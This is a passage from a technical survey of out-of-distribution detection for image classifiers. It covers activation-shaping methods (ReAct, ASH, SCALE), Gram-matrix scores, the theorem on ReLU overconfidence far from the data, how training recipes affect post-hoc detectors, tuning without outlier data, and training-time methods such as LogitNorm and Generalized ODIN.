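ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the penultimate-layer features and then usually compute the energy score from the new logits. They work best if OOD inputs concentrate much of their total activation in a few units. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) reported this pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The average activation for ID images was nearly the same in every unit, but for OOD images a few units had much higher averages than the rest.

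ReAct replaces each activation $h_i$ with $\min(h_i, c)$. The limit $c$ is typically the 90th percentile of activations on ID data, so most ID activations don't change.

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduces ASH, which sets the smallest activations to zero, often 90% of them. It has three variants. ASH-P leaves the remaining activations unchanged, ASH-B gives them all the same value, and ASH-S multiplies them by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all the original activations divided by the sum of the remaining ones. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SCALE, which calculates the same $r$ but multiplies every activation by $e^r$, setting none to zero.

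In an invented example, a known input produces two activations of 2 and eight of 1, while an unknown input produces two of 5 and eight of 0.25. Both sets sum to 12, so a logit that weights all units equally cannot separate the two inputs.

| Treatment | Sum for the known input | Sum for the unknown input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| ReAct, with a limit of 2 | 12 | 6 |
| ASH-P, keeping the top two | 4 | 10 |
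| ASH-S, keeping the top two | 80 | 33 |
| SCALE, with $r$ from the top two | 241 | 40 |

The known input's activation is spread more evenly, so its top two units account for a smaller share of the total. Its $r$ is 3, compared with 1.2 for the unknown input, and $e^r$ makes this difference much larger. In this example, pruning alone makes detection worse because it removes more activation from the known input.

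Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by modeling the activations as Gaussians with the negative values set to zero. In their ImageNet tests, AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more, while scaling alone raised it as they computed $r$ from fewer activations, down to the top 15%. But Djurisic and colleagues found that pruning alone cut the average FPR95 on ImageNet from 58.4% to 50.3%. The two papers used different OOD sets, which may explain the conflict. Real weights are also unequal, so small activations could add more noise than signal. In both papers, rescaling matters more than pruning. ASH-S, which does both, reached an average FPR95 of 22.8% in Djurisic and colleagues' comparison.

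Altering features can also change the predicted label. ReAct at the 90th percentile lowered ID accuracy on ImageNet from 75.1% to 73.8%. A system can avoid this by taking its label from the original features, but it must then compute the last layer twice. SCALE multiplies all the features by the same positive number, which preserves the order of the logits unless the last layer's bias terms change it.

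Sun and colleagues trace the unusual activations partly to batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each unit using its mean and variance on the training data. These statistics don't fit OOD inputs. When they recomputed the statistics from a batch of OOD images, the activations looked normal and the AUROC of the energy score on iNaturalist rose from 90.0% to 99.6%. A deployed system can't do this because it would need a batch of inputs already known to be OOD. Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because networks with two other kinds of normalisation showed similar patterns.

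These methods fail when the pattern is absent or the settings are wrong. If an unknown input activates many units evenly, ReAct hardly changes its activations and SCALE amplifies them as much as those of a known input. On a network with group normalisation, ReAct lowered the AUROC for Textures from 83.2% to 81.8%. On the original network, clipping at the 65th percentile instead of the 90th raised the average FPR95 from 31.4% to 74.6%, because it greatly reduced the ID activations too. Without clipping, the average FPR95 was 58.4%.

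### Gram statistics from many layers

Earlier layers can hold evidence that is missing from the last one. When Lee and colleagues combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 93.9% to 98.4%. They weighted the layers by training a small detector on validation samples. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, object that detectors trained this way depend on OOD examples and don't transfer to other kinds of outlier. Their own score also uses many layers but needs no OOD examples.

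A convolutional layer produces a set of channels, each a grid of activations over the image. Let $F_l$ be a matrix with one row per channel of layer $l$ and one column per position. The Gram matrix is $G_l = F_l F_l^\top$, and each entry measures how strongly two channels are active in the same places. Sastry and Oore also raise the activations to powers $p$ from 1 to 10, which gives more weight to the strongest ones:

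$$G_l^p = \left( F_l^p\, (F_l^p)^\top \right)^{1/p}$$

The powers and roots apply to each entry separately. For every class, the method records the lowest and highest value of each entry over the training images that the network assigns to that class. The network labels a new image, and the method compares the image's Gram entries with the ranges for that label. An entry inside its range adds nothing. If the highest recorded value is 50, an entry of 60 adds 0.2, the fraction by which it exceeds that maximum. The method totals these deviations for each layer, divides each total by the layer's average deviation on held-out ID images so that no layer dominates, and adds up the layers. The OOD score is the negative of this sum.

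The method relies on an unknown image labelled "dog" producing combinations of activity that no training image labelled "dog" produced. An unknown animal with dog-like fur and outlines could stay within every range and so have zero deviation. A single odd training image can also widen a range permanently, while a class with few examples may have ranges so narrow that ordinary new images fall outside them. Sastry and Oore accordingly stress the method's results on outliers far from the training data.

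### When the evidence is gone

Each step from the input to the softmax probabilities can lose information, and later steps can't restore it. The softmax gives the logits (10, 2, 1) and (3, −5, −6) the same probabilities. The last layer can lose much more, since with 512 features and 10 classes, features can vary in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours can use differences in those directions, but MSP, the maximum logit and energy can't.

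The same reasoning limits the feature scores. If an unknown input $x_u$ and a known input $x_k$ have identical features, $h(x_u) = h(x_k)$, then $s(h(x_u)) = s(h(x_k))$ for every function $s$, so no choice of distance, threshold or rescaling can separate them. Their features can be identical because ordinary training rewards a network only for telling the known classes apart. For example, a network can distinguish tomatoes from cucumbers by colour alone. If its features encode only colour, every feature score gives a red apple and a tomato the same value.

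Exact matches are probably rare, but partial overlap is enough to limit a detector. Suppose 30% of OOD inputs have features distributed exactly like those of ID inputs, and the other 70% are perfectly separable. The best possible AUROC from those features is 85%, and the lowest possible FPR95 is 28.5%. A better scoring function could help only if existing ones fall short of those limits, and exceeding the limits requires changing the network.

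Gram scores and ODIN can sometimes separate inputs whose penultimate features match, because Gram scores use earlier layers and ODIN's gradient depends on how the network responds to small changes in the input. Neither method can separate inputs that match on everything it measures.

### High confidence far from the training data

ReLU is a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of networks built with ReLU rises as inputs move away from the training data, although it seems natural to expect it to fall.

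A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on,

$$z(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a$$

for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. Unless two classes have exactly the same slope, the gap between the top logit and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$. With two classes, a gap that grows by 1 for each unit of $\alpha$, and no constant, the top probability is 73% at $\alpha = 1$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 10$. In the limit it reaches 100%. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

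ODIN's temperature doesn't help, since dividing the logit gap by 1,000 only means $\alpha$ has to be larger. The maximum logit and energy also fail when the top logit has a positive slope, because both then grow without limit. ReAct keeps the logits bounded, since every clipped feature lies between 0 and $c$, but the score can still fall within the normal range for known inputs.

If the features keep growing with $\alpha$, the Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, grows too, and the detector eventually flags the input. The nearest-neighbour detector has no such guarantee, because it scales features to length one. The direction of the features converges as $\alpha$ increases, and the limit may be close to a stored example.

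The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixels have a fixed range and a photograph can't be scaled up indefinitely. Benchmark outliers also aren't just scaled-up versions of ordinary pictures. But the proof does rule out any general guarantee that ReLU classifiers become uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. Other designs can offer one. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distances to the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU network, designed so that its probability dominates those of the original classes far from the training data. This requires changing the classifier, which a post-hoc method can't do.

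## How much does a post-hoc detector depend on how its network was trained?

Researchers usually develop and test post-hoc detectors on networks trained with a standard recipe, which for ImageNet is typically a ResNet-50 trained much as its inventors trained it. Practitioners often use networks trained with heavier augmentation, longer schedules or protection against adversarial attacks, and these can respond quite differently to unknown inputs. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured this effect by running 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. None of the recipes was designed for OOD detection.

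One network, the baseline, used the original training recipe. Fifteen were trained adversarially, on images with small perturbations added to mislead the network. Another 22 used some form of data augmentation, seven began with contrastive or self-supervised learning, and ten combined several techniques to raise accuracy. The last network had random filters that stayed fixed during training. The eight OOD sets were OpenOOD's two near-OOD and three far-OOD sets for ImageNet, two sets of small greyscale images (handwritten digits and clothing), and a collection of artificial images. Krumpl and colleagues also re-tuned the detectors' settings for the different networks, so a poor result isn't due only to settings chosen for the baseline.

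### Does a better classifier detect better?

Average detection performance across all detectors and OOD sets improved with ID accuracy up to the baseline's 76.19% and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.38 up to the baseline and −0.082 beyond it. Across the whole range it was 0.04, because the rise and the fall largely cancelled out.

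Adversarial training accounts for most of the rise. With a perturbation of zero, equivalent to ordinary training, the network had an accuracy of 75.9% and an average AUROC of 88.9%. With one of the strongest perturbations, these fell to 54.6% and about 71%. But adversarial training also shrinks the gaps between logits, so low accuracy may not be what hurts detection. A network trained on stylised images had an average AUROC of 84.7% despite an accuracy of only 60.2%.

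The fall in detection as accuracy rises is too weak to be much of a trend, although the most accurate networks did worse. All nine networks above 79% accuracy had average AUROCs between 74.3% and 86.7%, below the 88.9% from ordinary training. Two closely related recipes, A1 and A1h, produced almost identical accuracies (80.14% and 80.15%) but AUROCs of 84.7% and 75.7%. AugMix, however, improved both accuracy and detection. Beyond the baseline, accuracy is therefore a poor guide to detection, and the training recipe matters much more.

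Earlier studies had found a strong positive relationship between accuracy and AUROC. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained three methods on small benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between the two. They then compared ImageNet networks of several architectures, using two sets of 1,000 unknown classes. The correlation was 0.88 for the classes most similar to the known ones and 0.63 for the less similar ones. Among ResNets, it was at least 0.99 on both sets.

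Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, also found a positive correlation among 525 ImageNet classifiers. For each classifier, they ranked classes outside ImageNet-1K by the classifier's average confidence on their images, and used the ranking to build tests at 11 levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, detection was close to chance for every classifier. One hard class was the viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch, a known class. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

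Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Training with cross-entropy on unlimited data would achieve this. They assume a network with lower test error is closer to that ideal and so better calibrated. Its low confidence should then be a more reliable sign of a new class.

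It is doubtful that higher accuracy improves calibration, or that better calibration improves detection. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels, raised accuracy to 78.6%, but its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 18.8%, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. Calibration also only concerns inputs from the known classes, so even a perfectly calibrated network could be confident about an unknown one. Krumpl and colleagues found a rank correlation of just −0.17 between calibration error and detection, driven almost entirely by the adversarially trained networks.

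Krumpl and colleagues reconcile the conflicting results by arguing that each earlier study covered part of the same curve. Vaze and colleagues and Galil and colleagues compared many architectures using few detectors, so their correlations may partly reflect differences in network capacity. Krumpl and colleagues cite *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) for a negative correlation on large benchmarks. They argue that this study covered a narrow set of highly optimised networks and missed the rise at lower accuracies.

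This is plausible, but a study of one architecture can't show that capacity caused the earlier correlations. Vaze and colleagues also improved accuracy and detection on a small benchmark with 20 known classes by training longer and using stronger augmentation and label smoothing (which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence). Some recipes that damaged detection in the new study use the same techniques. The effect may depend on how heavily the techniques are used, or on the number of classes.

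### What MSP does with the network's mistakes

The earlier correlation also has a simpler cause when the score is MSP, the main score that Galil and colleagues used. A network tends to be less confident about the ID images it misclassifies, so their MSP scores can easily be confused with those of OOD images. In a study of mislabelled training data, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund had suggested that detectors mostly separate correctly classified images from everything else. To test this, Krumpl and colleagues calculated each AUROC separately for correctly classified and misclassified ID images.

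| Detector | Correct ID images against OOD | Misclassified ID images against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| Gram | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

MSP separates the network's correct answers from its mistakes much better than it separates those mistakes from unknown inputs. It measures the network's confidence in its label, which can be low because the class is unfamiliar or because the picture is a difficult example of a familiar class. The Gram score, which compares patterns of activity in many layers with those seen in training, is unaffected by whether the label is right, and its AUROC for detecting mistakes is at chance.

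The AUROC over all ID images is an average of the first two columns, weighted by the ID accuracy $a$:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

MSP's figures give an overall AUROC of 81.5% at 60% accuracy and 86.1% at 80%. The AUROC rises by 4.6 points because the network misclassifies fewer known images, even if it is no better at recognising unknown ones. The same change in accuracy does not affect the Gram score's AUROC. Some of the correlation between accuracy and detection therefore comes from MSP itself.

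However, the detectors respond to more than classification errors. On the baseline network, all 21 did better than chance at separating misclassified ID images from OOD images. Across all networks and detectors, AUROC was about ten points lower for misclassified ID images than for correctly classified ones, and detectors that did well on one group generally did well on the other (rank correlation 0.87). Flagging misclassified ID images is useful in a system that should withhold doubtful labels, but it is a false alarm in one that looks for new classes.

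### The pairing of network and detector

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which attributes part of the variation in AUROC to each factor alone and part to combinations of factors. If networks and detectors affected AUROC independently, the AUROC of any pairing could be predicted from how well the network and the detector each usually perform. The term for the network-detector pairing measures how far the actual results depart from that prediction.

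| Source of variation in AUROC | Share |
|---|---|
| Kind of OOD data (near, far, extreme or synthetic) | 34.22% |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.05% |
| Network alone | 9.69% |
| Detector alone | 7.08% |
| Pairing of detector and kind of OOD data | 5.30% |
| Pairing of network and kind of OOD data | 3.39% |
| Combination of all three | 8.66% |
| Unexplained | 10.62% |

The pairing of detector and network explains three times as much variation as the detector alone, so a ranking of detectors on one network may not hold on another. With 1,176 pairings, some of this variation would arise by chance, but the reported test statistic implies that chance accounts for only about 2.5 of the 21 points. The evidence for an effect from the combination of all three factors is weaker, since chance alone would produce about 7.5 of its 8.66 points.

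These shares depend on which networks, detectors and datasets a study includes. When Krumpl and colleagues left out near-OOD data, the pairing's share rose to about a third and the share for the kind of OOD data fell to about 7%. They argue that near-OOD data hides the differences between pairings because it is hard for every detector. When they left out far-OOD data instead, the pairing's share fell to 16.5%.

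### Specialists and generalists

ReAct, which clips unusually high activations, can fail badly on networks trained in certain ways. The next table gives the share of iNaturalist images that ReAct and the maximum logit each wrongly accepted on four of the networks. TorchVision 2 is a training recipe that combines Mixup, CutMix, label smoothing, stronger augmentation and averaging of the weights over the course of training.

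| Training recipe | ID accuracy | FPR95 of maximum logit | FPR95 of ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

On the original network, ReAct wrongly accepts about half as many unknown images as the maximum logit does. On the more accurate TorchVision 2 network, it wrongly accepts almost nine in ten of these images, which is more than the maximum logit does.

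Krumpl and colleagues trace the failure to the penultimate features. ReAct relies on known images activating the units fairly evenly and unknown images activating them unevenly. This contrast weakens with each successive recipe in the table. The feature vectors also become shorter and less varied. Under TorchVision 2, the share of activations close to zero is more than a hundred times the baseline's. The largest logits of known and unknown images also overlap more, which makes output-based scores worse at separating the two groups.

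SCALE, which rescales the features, also does very well on the baseline network but unevenly on others. Krumpl and colleagues call such detectors specialists and conclude that they are over-specialised to the standard training recipe, on which their designers probably developed them. Generalists rely on properties that training changes less. Gram uses statistics of joint activity, and fDBD uses the distance from an input's features to the boundaries between classes. On average, Gram's AUROC was only 1.7 points lower on the other networks than on the baseline, and fDBD's was 2.2 points lower.

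The specialists can still be a good choice. SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, and Gram came second with 6.54. But SCALE's results varied more, so it may perform badly on a particular network despite its good average. Krumpl and colleagues recommend the top-ranked benchmark methods for networks trained in the standard way. For heavily regularised networks, they prefer methods based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, Gram and relative Mahalanobis distance, unless the user can test the alternatives.

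Gram's high rank needs some caution. Zhang and colleagues report that Gram's AUROC with a standard ResNet-50 is 61.7% on near-OOD data and 79.7% on far-OOD data, well below MSP's 76.0% and 85.2%. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation, which follows the original method and includes intermediate layers. Also, three of their eight test sets consist of digits, clothing or artificial images, and early layers are often enough to detect such simple outliers. There is therefore stronger evidence that Gram is steady across training recipes than that it is among the best detectors of new classes in ordinary photographs.

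Wang and colleagues found that scores sensitive to the magnitude of a network's features consistently did well on large benchmarks. That advantage may depend on how the network was trained, because Mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2 apparently leave the magnitudes uninformative.

### From ResNets to transformers

The study's main limit is that it covers only one architecture. Krumpl and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that differences in network size and design would not obscure the effect of training. They also used existing networks, one per training recipe, and these recipes often differ in several ways at once. The results show that the recipe matters, but they rarely show which part of it is responsible or how much would change if the same recipe were run again.

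Changing the architecture can change how detectors rank, too. Zhang and colleagues compared detectors on a ResNet-50 and on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on the ResNet, did much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis distance did much better on them than on the ResNet. The transformers classified images more accurately, at 81.1% and 81.6%, about five points above the ResNet, but were not clearly better at detection.

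Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers have mostly designed post-hoc detectors around convolutional networks such as ResNets. Training may also be part of the explanation, because transformers usually need strong augmentation and regularisation, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of architecture. Krumpl and colleagues tested four ViT-B/16 networks trained only on ImageNet. These were also more accurate but no better at detection, and again the distance and statistics-based detectors held up while those that reshape activations did much worse. Four networks are too few to show how the training recipe and the detector interact in transformers.

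### Choosing settings without outliers

A user can re-tune the detector for their own network. Krumpl and colleagues did this with OOD validation images, which a user may not have. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, show that the choice of such images can change which detector performs best. They propose a tuning method that uses only the network's training data.

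The method removes some classes at random, trains a new network on the rest and treats the removed classes as unknown. It repeats this with different random choices and numbers of removed classes, then searches for the detector settings with the highest average AUROC. The user applies those settings to the original network, which was trained on all the classes. This assumes that the best settings for networks trained without a few classes also suit the original network.

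Mondal and colleagues compared tuning on removed classes with tuning on two simpler substitutes for outliers, images of random noise and ID images with small adversarial perturbations. They tuned five detectors: ReAct, ASH and nearest neighbours, which have one setting each, and VRA and PLF, which have three and seven. VRA and PLF both reshape activations with adjustable piecewise functions. Removing classes helped PLF most, giving it the best result of the three approaches in 10 of 12 comparisons on the CIFAR benchmarks and 12 of 15 on ImageNet. Tuning on noise could be much worse. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and MNIST as the unknown, it gave PLF an AUROC of 51.8%, compared with 78.7% after tuning on removed classes.

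For the three detectors with one setting, tuning on removed classes lost its advantage on ImageNet, where it gave the best result in only 9 of 45 comparisons. Most of the differences were small, but even one setting can matter a great deal. For nearest neighbours on a ResNet-50, with iNaturalist as the unknown data, the AUROC was 63.8% after tuning on noise, 86.4% after tuning on perturbed images and 86.0% after tuning on removed classes.

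The next table compares the method with OpenOOD's usual tuning on real outliers. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | Tuned on OpenOOD's outliers | Tuned on removed classes |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.4% / 93.7% | 77.4% / 92.6% |
| ASH | 78.2% / 95.7% | 78.2% / 95.3% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 71.1% / 90.2% | 71.5% / 89.9% |
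| VRA | 77.8% / 94.9% | 75.3% / 91.9% |
| PLF | 76.8% / 95.3% | 78.1% / 91.9% |

The three simpler detectors lose at most about one point without real outliers. PLF gains on near-OOD data and loses 3.4 points on far-OOD data, probably because the removed classes come from the same collection as the known ones and so resemble near-OOD inputs. VRA does worse on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. Some of the far-OOD gap may also arise because OpenOOD's validation images share a source with one of the far-OOD test sets.

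The method removes the need for outliers but requires much more training. In their ImageNet-1K experiments, Mondal and colleagues varied the number of removed classes across six values and made five random selections for each, which meant training 30 extra networks per architecture. They tested only convolutional networks and note that transformers would need more computation. The user also needs the original training data and should train the extra networks with the original recipe, because the pairing depends strongly on training. Someone who downloaded a finished network may have neither the data nor the recipe, so a detector with few or no settings is safer for them.

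## What do confidence-enhancement methods change in training?

Because the training recipe strongly affects post-hoc detectors, confidence-enhancement methods change the recipe to improve detection. They all assume that a constraint learned from ID data alone will also shape the network's response to OOD inputs.

No loss of this kind can enforce that, because it depends only on the outputs for training images. Two networks that agree on every training image have the same loss, however differently they respond to an unknown one. The assumption is still reasonable, because the same weights process every input. But it is more plausible for some unknown inputs than others, and each method has cases where it is doubtful.

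The table lists what each method changes and which score its network usually needs afterwards.

| Method | Change to training | Usual score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| LogitNorm | Fixes the length of the logit vector inside the loss | MSP, from the raw logits |
| Generalized ODIN | Divides a term for each class by a shared term | The largest class term |
| Confidence branch | Adds an output that estimates confidence | That output |
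| Rotation prediction | Adds the task of recognising how far an image has been turned | Class confidence minus the rotation loss |
| CIDER | Pulls each class together and pushes classes apart | Distance to stored training examples |
| RankOOD | Trains the order of the logits as well as the top one | Agreement with the expected order and logit values |

### Why logits keep growing

Suppose a network gives an image the logits (2, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. That class gets a probability of 66.5%, and the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, is 0.41. Doubling the logits raises the probability to 86.7% and cuts the loss to 0.14. Multiplying the original logits by five gives 99.3% and 0.007. The predicted label is the same each time, but the loss keeps falling and never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it by enlarging the logits.

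Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, tracked the length of the logit vector (the square root of the sum of the squared logits) while a network trained on CIFAR-10. The length grew for CIFAR-10 images and for SVHN house numbers, which were not in the training data. Training can therefore produce overconfidence on unknown inputs, because the weights that enlarge the logits of known images also enlarge those of other images.

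Detection suffers because the logits of unknown inputs grow almost as much as those of known ones. Large logits alone don't harm it. With two classes, multiplying every input's logits by the same number changes the top probabilities but not how the inputs rank by them, and detection depends only on that ranking.

### LogitNorm

Wei and colleagues' method, LogitNorm, divides the logits by their length $\|z\|$ and a fixed temperature $T$ before computing the loss:

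$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/(T\|z\|)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/(T\|z\|)}}$$

Doubling all the logits also doubles their length, so the two changes cancel:

$$\frac{2z}{T\|2z\|} = \frac{z}{T\|z\|}$$

The logits (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) therefore have the same loss. The network can lower the loss only by turning the logit vector towards the correct class.

LogitNorm divides the logit vector by its length only during training. At test time the detector computes MSP from the raw logits, as *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) also notes. This matters because much of the difference useful for detection is in the vector's length, which the loss ignores. Wei and colleagues compared LogitNorm with ordinary cross-entropy and with cross-entropy plus a penalty on long logit vectors. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, and the last column gives the average over six OOD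 sets.

| Training loss | Logit length, CIFAR-10 | Logit length, SVHN | Ratio | Average FPR95 of MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.2 | 49.5% |
| Cross-entropy with length penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.1 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.0 | 15.7% |

The penalty makes the logits much shorter for both known and unknown images, and detection gets worse. With LogitNorm, known images have logits three times as long as unknown ones. The loss doesn't depend on logit length, so this gap is a by-product of training and might not appear for every kind of unknown input.

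Photographs of scenes are one doubtful case for LogitNorm. CIFAR-100 includes classes such as mountain, road and sea, so an unfamiliar scene may produce a long logit vector that points towards one of them. On a CIFAR-100 network, LogitNorm reduced the average FPR95 from 79.8% to 58.5%, but reduced the FPR95 for the scenes of Places365 only from 81.1% to 80.2%. The average gain also depends on the set-up. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used a different network and a slightly different group of OOD sets, and LogitNorm reduced FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 83.1% to 78.4%.

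LogitNorm changes which score works best. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the energy score had a much lower average FPR95 than MSP (26.8% against 49.5%). On the LogitNorm network, MSP did better than energy (15.7% against 19.1%), and ODIN did best (13.0%). The LogitNorm network's raw probabilities are far too low to read as chances of being correct, with a calibration error of 67%. Fitting one temperature on held-out ID data reduces that error to 0.4%, so a system that shows users its confidence needs this step.

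### How small the temperature must be

Wei and colleagues prove a lower bound on the LogitNorm loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN}} \ge \log\left(1 + (K-1)\,e^{-2/T}\right)$$

After the division, the logit vector has length $1/T$, so every logit lies between $-1/T$ and $1/T$. The correct logit can therefore exceed any other by at most $2/T$. If it exceeded all $K-1$ others by that much, the loss would equal its lower bound. At $T=1$, this bound is 0.80 for 10 classes and 4.91 for 1,000.

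The bound is correct, but with more than two classes no network can reach it. A logit of $1/T$ already uses up the whole length of the vector, which leaves zero for all the others. The best possible arrangement makes the correct logit slightly smaller than $1/T$ and all the others equal and slightly negative. The correct logit then leads by $\sqrt{K/(K-1)}/T$, which is close to $1/T$ when there are many classes, so the true minimum is

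$$\log\left(1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\sqrt{K/(K-1)}\,/\,T}\right)$$

| $T$ | Bound, 10 classes | True minimum, 10 classes | Bound, 1,000 classes | True minimum, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.42 | 4.91 | 5.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.0004 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | below 0.0001 | 0.0002 | below 0.0001 | 0.044 |
| 0.04 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

A network that gives 1,000 classes equal probabilities has a loss of 6.91. At $T=1$, perfect training could lower this only to 5.91, at which the correct class has a probability of 0.27%. Wei and colleagues warn that such a high minimum loss makes the network hard to optimise. One reason is that the softmax stays nearly flat, so the loss pushes down every wrong class's score about equally, even for classes the network never confuses with the right one.

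$T$ therefore has to be well below 1. For the correct class to be able to reach 99%, $T$ can be at most about 0.155 with 10 classes and 0.087 with 1,000. The limit falls slowly as the number of classes $K$ grows because it depends on the logarithm of $K$. The published bound would allow values nearly twice as large.

These limits are only upper bounds. At $T=0.001$ the loss multiplies the normalised logits by 1,000, so a lead of 0.01 for the correct class becomes a lead of 10, and the loss is almost zero before the logit vector points clearly towards that class. Wei and colleagues searched values of $T$ between 0.001 and 0.05, using random noise as validation outliers, and chose 0.04 for CIFAR-10.

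### A separate term for confidence

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, trace overconfidence to an assumption built into the softmax. Its probabilities are conditional on the input belonging to a known class:

$$p(y \mid \text{ID}, x) = \frac{p(y, \text{ID} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)}$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an image is ID, and a 9% chance that it is ID and shows a dog. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 90%, the ratio of the second number to the first, even though the image is 90% likely to be OOD.

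Hsu and colleagues build the same ratio into the network by computing each logit as

$$z_k(x) = \frac{h_k(x)}{g(x)}$$

The class term $h_k$ measures how well the features match class $k$. In the most robust version, it is the cosine of the angle between the features and a learned vector for the class. The shared term $g$ is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the same features. The network trains with ordinary cross-entropy loss, and can reduce that loss by raising $h_k$ for the correct class or by lowering $g$. Hsu and colleagues expect the network to reach a high $h_k$ easily for typical images, and to rely on lowering $g$ for unusual ones.

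The detector then leaves out $g$ and uses the largest $h_k$ as its score. For example, a known dog might have a class term of 0.8 for "dog", 0 for every other class, and $g=0.1$, while an unknown animal has 0.4 for "dog", 0 for every other class, and $g=0.05$. The top logit is 8 in both cases, so any score based on the logits is the same, but the known dog's largest class term is twice the unknown animal's.

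Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't guarantee this split. In the version where $h_k$ is an ordinary weighted sum of features, doubling both $h_k$ and $g$ leaves every logit unchanged, so the loss can't determine how large each should be. That version did poorly on CIFAR-100 until the researchers added dropout that randomly removed 70% of the features during training.

The method chooses how much to perturb each input without using outliers, which the original ODIN needs for this step. It tries six perturbation sizes and keeps the one that raises the average score of held-out ID images the most. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and SVHN as the outliers, the complete method had an AUROC of 95.9%, compared with 78.1% for MSP on an ordinary network.

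Confidence-enhancement methods may not reliably detect a change of class without a change of style. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, which shows the same objects in several styles, and tested it on other parts of the collection.

| Test images | What changed | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | Class | 75.1% | 69.8% |
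| Sketches of known classes | Style | 75.5% | 84.5% |
| Quick drawings of known classes | Style | 78.8% | 96.9% |
| Sketches of new classes | Both | 81.8% | 89.1% |

Generalized ODIN was worse than MSP at detecting new classes in photographs but much better at detecting new styles. Hsu and colleagues count both as OOD, so they treat better detection of new styles as a success. It causes more false alarms, however, in an application that should recognise a sketched dog as a dog.

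A confidence branch, proposed by DeVries and Taylor in 2018, is a more direct way to learn a separate confidence term. The network has an extra output between 0 and 1, and when that output is low, training mixes the correct answer into the prediction and adds a penalty. The training loss is therefore lowest when the network gives low confidence to inputs it would otherwise get wrong. But mistakes on known classes differ from unknown inputs, and a network that labels nearly all its training images correctly has few mistakes to learn from. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) lists a near-OOD AUROC of 71.6% on CIFAR-100 for the branch, compared with 80.3% for MSP on an ordinary network.

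### Rotation prediction

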